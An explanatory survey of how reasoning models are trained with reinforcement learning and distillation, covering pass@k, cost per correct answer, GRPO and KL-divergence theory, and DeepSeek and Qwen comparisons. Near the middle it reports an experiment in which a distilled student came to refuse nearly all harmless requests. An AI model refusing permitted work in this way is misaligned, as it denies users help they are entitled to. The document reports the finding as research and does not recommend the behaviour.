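# Reasoning models trained with distillation and reinforcement learning: efficiency gains and what they mean for evaluating capabilities

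## How reasoning models are trained and what efficiency means

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Researchers call these steps a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) cautions that the name "reasoning model" describes a kind of output and does not imply that the model reasons as a person does. Developers make reasoning models by reinforcement learning, distillation, or a mixture of the two. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. In distillation, a model learns from another model.

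The first widely known reasoning model was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and has since deprecated. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer, but gave few details of the training. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the resulting models for anyone to download. By July 2026, Raschka was describing reasoning models as a standard part of new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family offered five or six effort settings for each model size.

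### Training, from base model to student

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. To write, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Longer answers therefore take more computation. Providers charge by the token, including for the reasoning trace, even when the user never sees it. Across the reasoning-enabled runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the trace accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task.

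Take the question "What is 4 + 3 × 5?" The answer is 19. Someone who adds before multiplying gets 35.

Training starts with a base model. A developer makes one by having a model predict the next token across a large body of text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens of text for the base model behind R1. A base model might continue the question above with "19", or with "What is 6 + 2 × 4?", because one exercise often follows another in ordinary text.

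In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adapts the base model to a task by collecting questions with good written solutions and training the model to make each token of those solutions more probable. For the sum, a solution could read: "Multiplication comes first: 3 × 5 = 15. Then 4 + 15 = 19." Everything before the final 19 is a very short reasoning trace. Real traces are much longer, and the mathematics examples that DeepSeek assembled for fine-tuning averaged about 6,100 tokens.

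Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a way to check the answer but no written solution. The model attempts the question many times, and a small program compares each final answer with 19, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable, using formulas given in the next section. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, a version it trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

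R1-Zero's score depended only on its final answer and its formatting. An attempt that reached the correct answer, 19, through two reasoning errors that cancelled out would have scored as high as a sound one. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out a similar problem with wrong answers. If a model answers 35, the reward shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the model mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic error.

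R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Accuracy and length both jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so the token budget was already affecting the score during training.

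In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model that is usually larger or better at the task. The two main forms differ in which model writes the text the student trains on. In off-policy distillation, the teacher might solve 4 + 3 × 5 by writing "3 × 5 = 15, then 4 + 15 = 19", and the student trains to reproduce that text. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. DeepSeek used this method to make six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from about 800,000 examples it had collected while building R1. The student gets feedback on every token, but only in situations that appear in the teacher's text. If the student later starts the same problem with "4 + 3 = 7", a mistake the teacher never makes, it hasn't been trained to recover, and in a long trace such errors compound.

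On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher grade text that the student writes. Suppose the student writes "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35." The teacher computes the probability it would have assigned to each token at that point, and training penalises the tokens to which the teacher assigns a much lower probability than the student does. Most of the penalty should fall where the student starts to add first. The final 35 should draw little, because it follows from the preceding text. Thinking Machines observed this pattern with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic, and the teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of argument but not the wrong final answer.

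### Counting correct attempts

Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so the same model can get the sum right once and wrong the next time. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct. Evaluators often estimate it from many attempts: DeepSeek ran each AIME problem 64 times and took the average. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

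pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets the sum right 30% of the time has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to a benchmark's average accuracy gives too high an answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that made the measure standard, shows three programming problems that the company's Codex model solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula would turn their average, 0.36, into a pass@10 of 99%. Calculated separately, the three problems have pass@10 values of about 100%, 84% and 5%, which average 63%. Even with 100 attempts, Codex would have only a 39% chance of solving the hardest one.

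Small samples cause a further error, because an evaluator can only estimate p, and using that estimate in the simple formula makes pass@k too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts (200 in their tests), count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 92% by this method and 83% by the simple formula.

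A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Programmers can sometimes do this by running tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed the tests. When they instead chose the attempt with the highest average token probability, without using the tests, Codex-S solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 attempts was lost.

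### Three kinds of efficiency

Papers on reasoning models use "efficient" for at least three different savings.

One meaning of efficiency is less computation in training. DeepSeek reported that training R1-Zero and R1, including preparing the fine-tuning data, took 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Those figures exclude the base model. Claims about distillation need similar care, since a student model can be very cheap to train if somebody else has already paid for the teacher.

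Another saving comes from running a smaller model, which needs less memory and does less computation for each token, so users usually pay less per token. The last saving comes from using fewer tokens per answer. A developer can achieve any of these savings without the others, and a user's bill depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens.

An invented example shows how the sums work. Both models here are imaginary.

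| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Tokens per answer | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Cost per answer | $0.04 | $0.0025 |
| Cost per correct answer | $0.047 | $0.0031 |

The last row is the cost of an answer divided by the chance that it is correct. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) justifies this division by noting that if each attempt succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the first correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average. Model B's lower price and shorter answers each reduce the cost by a factor of four, so it costs a sixteenth as much per answer. It costs about a fifteenth as much per correct answer.

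If model B wrote 80,000 tokens per answer, its price per token would still be a quarter of A's, but each answer would cost $0.04, the same as A's, and each correct answer would cost $0.05, slightly more than A's. The figures in the table don't depend on either model's training cost.

Cost per correct answer also has limits. The argument about repeated attempts works for a single problem, and only if the user can recognise a correct answer. If model A can never solve the 15% of problems it fails, retries will not help, and $0.047 is just its total spending divided by its total successes. The average also shows little about what the last few points of accuracy cost. Over 100 questions, model A would cost $4.00 and model B $0.25, so model A's five additional correct answers would cost an extra $3.75, or 75 cents each. Whether that is too much depends on how serious a wrong answer would be for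 the user.

Real models differ by similar amounts. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave several commercial models the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Both had one attempt per problem, so their difference in accuracy is well within the statistical uncertainty, but their difference in cost per attempt is not.

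A model that uses more tokens can still cost less to run. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting scored 82.5%, and GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 82.0%. The DeepSeek model used 26 times as many tokens but cost about half as much for the whole set ($4.70 against $9.50) because its price per token was much lower. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had a much lower price per token than GPT-5.4, but its long outputs raised its total cost to $12.60, and its accuracy was slightly lower. Du and colleagues picked problems on which models differ widely in token use, so the gaps would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark.

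None of three studies found that smaller models use fewer tokens, and two found that they use more. On OckBench, Du and colleagues found that going from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 397-billion one raised accuracy from 21.5% to 67.5% and cut average output by a factor of 4.4. *When2Think* (2026) reports the same direction for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3 models on school mathematics. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no such trend among the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled difficulty, the larger students solved more, but how output length grew with problem size did not vary systematically with model size. Differences in how the studies counted tokens may explain part of the disagreement. OckBench's averages include wrong answers, which small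 models give far more often, while the study of the distilled students looked at the tokens needed to reach a correct answer.

All these comparisons need an accuracy figure for each model, but a reasoning model has more than one, depending on how it is run. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.1% with reasoning switched on, using an average of 8,728 tokens, and 53.0% with reasoning switched off, using an average of 1,943. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave three scores for the 2024 AIME: 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Evaluators have to choose which of these scores, at which budget, counts as the model's capability.

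## What theory says about distillation and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning and distillation both change the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but their formulas differ in which probabilities they change and by how much. These differences lead to predictions about how fast a model learns, which training signals are wasted, and whether a student can outperform its teacher.

### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

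DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. The model makes G attempts, and attempt i receives a reward r_i. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the advantage of that attempt as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model tries 4 + 3 × 5 four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

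Training then changes the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage. If the correct attempt began with a false start, the false start gets the same advantage of +1.73 as the step that corrected it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single success in 16 attempts would have an advantage of +3.87.

The full formula also limits how much the model changes. It uses the ratio of an attempt's probability after the change to its probability before, and pushing that ratio past a set limit brings no further benefit. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

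If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the group's mean of 0. The formula would give 0/0, and implementations set the advantage to zero, so the rewards have no effect on the parameters. The same happens if all four succeed. When a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) puts this chance at 43% for a question the model solves 90% of the time and 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Hard questions have the same problem. With a 1% success rate and DeepSeek's groups of 16, about 85% of groups would contain no correct attempt.

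Larger groups help when p is small, but not when it is zero. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no method of choosing questions can create a training signal on a question the model never solves. Several variants of GRPO replace the mean with a different baseline, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that any baseline taken from the group leaves zero advantage when all rewards are equal.

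The missing information has to come from outside the group. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on operations research problems, tried replacing one failed attempt with a verified solution. It also tried a fixed baseline of 0.1, which gives each zero-reward attempt an advantage of −0.1. The verified solution gives the model a working example to learn from, but someone must already have that solution. The fixed baseline only makes the model less likely to repeat its failures.

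*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between a model's relative performance during training and the share of questions on which all its attempts failed. Weaker models fail more questions anyway, so the correlation doesn't establish that the lack of a training signal from those questions caused their lower performance.

### Off-policy distillation and forward KL

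For a question x and a teacher's solution y, the cross-entropy loss used in off-policy distillation is

L = −Σ_t log π_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

where π_S is the student's probability for token y_t, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the student assigns more probability to what the teacher wrote.

Take a single position, the first token of a solution to 4 + 3 × 5, and suppose only three tokens are possible. "4" leads to adding first, "3" leads to multiplying first, and "First" could lead to either. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices:

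KL(teacher ‖ student) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.373 nats

The average cross-entropy at this position is 1.175 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), which is the forward KL plus 0.802 nats for the teacher's randomness. Training the student can't change the teacher's randomness, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. This works even without access to the teacher's probabilities because, as Thinking Machines notes, training on solutions sampled from the teacher leads to the same objective.

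A student's errors can compound because the loss covers only the teacher's text. Suppose a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each token of departing from the kind of text it was trained on, and never recovers once it does. Its chance of completing a trace of 6,100 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics examples, without doing so would be 0.999^6100, or about 0.2%. Real models often recover, so this is an extreme case, but it shows why compounding errors matter more for reasoning models than for models that write short answers.

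### On-policy distillation and reverse KL

On-policy distillation averages over the student's choices instead. At each position it minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). The signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

| First token | Student | Teacher | Signal: ln(teacher/student) | Student probability × signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
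| "4" (adds first) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.099 | −0.659 |
| "3" (multiplies first) | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.847 | +0.254 |
| "First" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.405 |

The reverse KL is the total with its sign changed, about 0.405 nats. Computing it exactly requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Most implementations save computation by using only the token the student wrote. If the student writes "4", training lowers the probability of "4" with a strength of 1.099. If it writes "3", training raises the probability of "3" with a strength of 0.847. Over many attempts these signals average −0.405, but each one is a noisy estimate.

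### How much information an attempt provides

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that reinforcement learning provides roughly the same amount of information per attempt regardless of length, while supervised learning provides more as the number of tokens grows. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 1% success rate, the average is about 0.08 bits. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, so by this count it received at most about 5.3 million bits. A teacher that grades each token of the student's text returns 6,100 scores for a 6,100-token attempt.

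Thinking Machines tested a consequence of the argument with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. On about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, reinforcement learning could supply about 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter had 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information, and it learned as well as full training did. This result fits the prediction, but it shows only that a small change to the model was enough, not how much information the rewards contained. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why reinforcement learning works as well as it does if the argument is right.

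The comparison with distillation also depends on the teacher's scores being largely independent. If 6,100 scores mostly repeat the same correction, they contain far less information than 6,100 independent scores would.

### Supervising one token in two thousand

Liu, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* by discarding almost all of the scores. They trained nine teacher-student pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on mathematics problems, with attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse versions used only a few tokens per attempt, sometimes only one, to update the parameters. The table gives accuracy for two of the pairs, averaged over three contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament) with eight attempts per problem.

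| Tokens used for training | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 8B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 8.7% | 19.3% |
| One random token per attempt | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| A random 0.1% of tokens | 25.6% | 44.4% |
| The token with the highest signal | 29.0% | 48.1% |
| The tokens with the highest and lowest signals | 28.9% | 49.3% |
| All tokens | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 59.0% | 46.8% |

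Liu and colleagues found a sparse version that beat full supervision for seven of the nine pairs and matched it for the other two. That count uses the best of six sparse versions for each pair, which favours sparse supervision, and differences of a point or two on such small contests could be chance.

Training on a random 0.1% of the scores is a cleaner test of the information argument because it involves no selection. In both pairs in the table, it produced about nine-tenths of the gain from full supervision, so the number of scores is a very poor measure of useful information. The results with one chosen token are harder to interpret because the teacher still has to score the whole attempt to find the highest signal, and the position of one token among 8,192 can itself convey up to 13 bits.

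One reason for the redundancy is that learning at one position carries over to others. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a student on 64 stored attempts at a single question and found that using more than the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt added little accuracy. They then divided the first 4,096 tokens of the longer attempts into four blocks and trained on one block at a time. This reduced the gap between student and teacher by about 92% in the block they used and by 46% to 70% in the other blocks. The student learned nearly as easily from late tokens as from early ones, but it could also learn much of the same material from other parts of the attempts.

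Most tokens also have little effect even under full supervision. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, derived the size of the push that one written token gives to the student's scores for the next token:

size = 2 × |ln(teacher/student)| × (1 − student probability)

In the example above, writing "4" gives a push of 2 × 1.099 × 0.4, or 0.88, and writing "3" gives 2 × 0.847 × 0.7, or 1.19. The push is larger for "3", even though the two models disagree less about it, because the student was less likely to write it. In the attempts that Shao and colleagues examined, the 5% of tokens with the largest disagreements accounted for 54% of the total push, and the top 10% accounted for 75%.

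Training on extra tokens can even do harm. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 30.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, when trained on every token, and 38.4% when trained on a random 80% of them. A student as large as the teacher gained much less from dropping tokens, scoring 72.6% when trained on a random 30% and 71.2% when trained on all of them.

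Part of the problem is that the signal depends only on the ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token. Student and teacher probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 give the same signal as 0.0001 and 0.001, although both models assign the token a very low probability in the second case. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the 10% of tokens with the strongest signals, tokens to which both models assigned a probability of 1% or less made up a fifth of the selection but half of the total signal. Replacing these tokens raised accuracy from 25.6% to 38.4%.

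Liu and colleagues also looked at which tokens receive the extreme signals in one pair. The highest signals often fell on words that steer the reasoning, such as "Wait" or "Therefore", and on digits and mathematical notation. The lowest fell mostly on correct tokens that the teacher would have written differently, and only a few on mathematical errors. Marking the student's mistakes, as in the frying-pan example, is therefore only part of what the teacher does.

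These findings weaken the information argument but don't refute it. A student can learn more per attempt from a teacher's scores than from a pass-or-fail reward, but the benefit grows much more slowly than the length of the attempt. Sparse supervision doesn't remove the largest use of compute in training, because the student still has to write every attempt in full. It also depends on each token having its own signal. In preliminary experiments by Liu and colleagues, GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, did not improve the model when it used so few tokens. With Gemma and Mistral models, even ordinary on-policy distillation did not improve the students, so the researchers could not test the sparse version on them.

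### Which tokens the student learns first

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but they move the student toward that match differently. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, compare how strongly each one pushes on a given token. Forward KL pushes in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's own probability. In the example, forward KL pushes "3" up by 0.40 and reverse KL by a similar 0.38.

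Forward and reverse KL have very different effects when the student almost never writes the token that the teacher prefers. Suppose there are only two options, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.7 while the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL pushes that token up by 0.70, but reverse KL by only 0.008. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' formula, which assigns unlikely tokens a larger effect once the student has written them. The student writes an unlikely token so rarely that its average effect is small.

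Strauss and colleagues turn this into a result about speed. Let p be the student's initial probability for a token that the teacher prefers. With forward KL, the number of updates the student needs grows no faster than ln(1/p). With reverse KL it grows at least as fast as

(1/p)^a / ln(1/p), where a = 1/(1 + ln(V − 1))

and V is the size of the vocabulary. With only two tokens, a equals 1. Lowering p from one in a thousand to one in a million then doubles the forward KL bound but multiplies the reverse KL bound by 500. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a is about 0.08, and the reverse KL bound doesn't rise at all over that range. The proof therefore guarantees a large gap only for tiny vocabularies or extremely small probabilities.

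The evidence for realistic vocabularies comes from experiments. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to complete programs using 96 software functions released after the student. When the student initially gave the correct function name a probability of 0.001 or less, training with forward KL quickly raised that probability to the teacher's level, while reverse KL raised it much more slowly. An equal mixture of the two did about as well as forward KL.

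The result changed when the students already had some skill. On competition mathematics, where they started at 13% and 23% accuracy, reverse KL matched or beat forward KL, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher. Strauss and colleagues suggest that forward KL pushes a small student to copy reasoning it can't carry out, while reverse KL builds on solutions it can already produce. If so, reverse KL is better suited to strengthening existing abilities than to teaching new ones.

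The order of learning also depends on whether training compares single tokens or complete answers. Most current methods compare the student and teacher one token at a time, and usually learn early positions somewhat sooner. A method that minimises reverse KL over the whole answer also favours tokens after which the student and teacher already agree, so it tends to learn the end of an answer first. Strauss and colleagues prove that this can fail badly in a task with L left-or-right choices, where only the path that goes left every time is correct. The teacher nearly always goes left, but after a wrong first turn it chooses at random, as the untrained student does. Because the two models agree perfectly after that wrong turn, whole-answer training sends the student the wrong way after a single update, and recovery takes time exponential in L². Token-by-token training needs on the order of L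 ln L updates.

A similar bias appeared in language models. Strauss and colleagues trained a student on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with a teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. After whole-answer training, the student refused nearly all the harmless requests. Refusals are short and formulaic, which makes them easy to agree on.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove another guarantee about speed in *An RL View of OPD*. It concerns regret, which is how far a student falls short of the best possible result, summed over K rounds of training. For an idealised method, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of K, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This method tracks every reward function consistent with past attempts and acts on the most favourable. The guarantee doesn't cover the version they trained, which matches the teacher's log-probabilities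 and adds a bonus for variety.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

If on-policy distillation reached its optimum, the student would be a copy of the teacher and could do no better. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, found a way past this limit by rewriting the objective. They introduce a reference model, usually the student before training, and show that minimising reverse KL is the same as maximising

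average of log(teacher/reference) − KL(student ‖ reference)

This is a reinforcement learning problem. The reward is the amount by which the teacher favours an answer more than the reference does, and the penalty keeps the student near the reference. Ordinary distillation gives the two parts equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor λ, which makes the best student

log(student) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [log(teacher) − log(reference)]

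up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With λ above 1, the student goes past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. They call this reward extrapolation. In the running example, with the untrained student as the reference and λ = 1.5, the probability of "3" goes from 0.3 in the reference and 0.7 in the teacher to 0.83 in the best student. That of "4" falls from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.09.

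The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so extrapolation exaggerates the teacher's departures from the reference whether they are improvements or mistakes. It helps if they are mostly improvements. Conditions were favourable in Yang and colleagues' main experiment. They made several teachers by applying reinforcement learning to copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, each in a different field, and then distilled all of them back into the original. Extrapolation was the only method they tested that produced a single student better than every teacher in that teacher's own field.

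Extrapolation also beat ordinary on-policy distillation when Yang and colleagues paired a large teacher with a small student. They got better results for these pairs when the reference was the teacher before reinforcement learning, because the reward then reflects what the teacher learned in that stage and not the general differences between a large model and a small one. However, developers often don't release that earlier version. In one of their comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found no advantage over ordinary distillation. Extrapolation scored 58.4% against 58.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, and 34.4% against 35.9% on MATH-500.

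The same idea allows a weaker model to teach a stronger one. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference to train a larger student. In seven of eight settings, using only the tenth of positions where the two versions differed most worked better than using every position, and in the eighth it worked equally well.

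A student can also outperform its teacher without any change to the reward. In the table above, the 8-billion-parameter student slightly outscored its smaller teacher under full supervision and under some of the sparse versions. When it was trained on the highest-signal token alone, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 19.3% to 48.1%, but its reverse KL from the teacher also rose, from 0.27 to 1.12, which means it became less like the teacher. Closeness to the teacher therefore can't fully explain why distillation works.

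### What the derivations leave to experiment

Strauss and colleagues' results about speed assume a student that stores a separate, freely adjustable set of probabilities for every possible preceding text. Real models use the same parameters for all texts, so a change at one position alters predictions at others, as in Yao and colleagues' four blocks.

Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) include this effect in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, where they show that the squared size of an update is the product of three quantities: how strongly the teacher and student disagree, how readily the student's parameters respond to that disagreement, and how far the changes from different positions reinforce one another rather than cancel out. A strong teacher can therefore have little effect. In their experiments, teachers made by further training a model of the student's size with reinforcement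 learning produced large gains, while larger teachers with higher benchmark scores produced very small ones. The formula helps explain this difference afterwards, but the last two quantities depend on the particular student and teacher, and researchers have to measure them during training.

Each update also changes what the student writes next, and so what the teacher grades. Hong and colleagues found that a poorly prepared student could come to agree with its teacher on individual tokens while its full answers became less coherent, until the teacher's signals became unreliable. Training first on the teacher's own solutions prevented this. That stage barely improved accuracy by itself, but after enough of it, on-policy distillation produced substantial gains on AIME problems. The theory doesn't predict how much preparation is enough, and a student's accuracy after the preparation stage is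 a poor indicator of whether it has had enough.

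## Experiments that compare distillation with reinforcement learning

Researchers compare distillation with reinforcement learning by training copies of the same model with each method and giving them the same tests. In the best-known comparisons, the distilled models scored much higher, often with a small fraction of the compute. Their lead shrinks or disappears with some starting models, and the compute savings depend on whether the developer also has to train the teacher.

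### DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison

DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model made by Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over five million attempts. The other copy had no reinforcement learning. It went through two or three passes of supervised fine-tuning on the same 800,000 or so examples as DeepSeek's other R1 students. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results:

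| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model did better on every test and came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME. Even a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on the AIME, well above the 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. It did slightly worse than that model on science and programming. The smaller model started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, which probably accounts for some of its lead on the AIME.

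The two copies were trained on different questions as well as by different methods, and the distilled one learned from a 671-billion-parameter teacher that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to make a small model good at reasoning, but that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

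DeepSeek also had trouble getting reinforcement learning to work on small models. Early runs with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, however, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 came out, so the model could not have learned its reasoning from the traces of earlier reasoning models. Its specialised mathematical training may be why it improved when the other small models did not.

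### Qwen's comparison from a shared checkpoint

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more closely matched experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that had already gone through off-policy distillation. The team then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the tokens that the student writes. Training at this stage used only mathematics and programming questions.

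| | Shared checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.4% | 86.9% | 88.3% |
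| GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | not given | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced larger gains than reinforcement learning on every test and took a tenth of the GPU hours. It led by 7 to 10 points on the AIME and on programming, but by only 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 on MMLU-Redux, which test subjects outside the training questions. The Qwen team interpreted the higher pass@64 on the AIME as a sign that the teacher had widened the range of problems the student could solve, but each AIME has 30 problems, so the increase amounts to one more problem per contest.

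*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) finds that a single update takes about as much computation in on-policy distillation as in reinforcement learning. Both methods run the text through two models and then calculate the changes to one of them. The second model is the reference copy in reinforcement learning and the teacher in on-policy distillation. The two methods use similar amounts of computation per update when the teacher is only slightly larger than the student, but distillation would use more with a much larger teacher. The tenfold saving from on-policy distillation must therefore come from needing fewer updates, or fewer and shorter attempts per update. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student soon picked up the teacher's shorter way of reasoning. After the initial stage, each training step took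 less time than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning, despite the larger second model.

### Thinking Machines' replication

Thinking Machines set out to reproduce Qwen's result with Qwen3-8B-Base. It first fine-tuned the model on 400,000 questions with solutions written by QwQ-32B, another Qwen reasoning model, which brought the model's score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using roughly 77,000 questions with four attempts at each.

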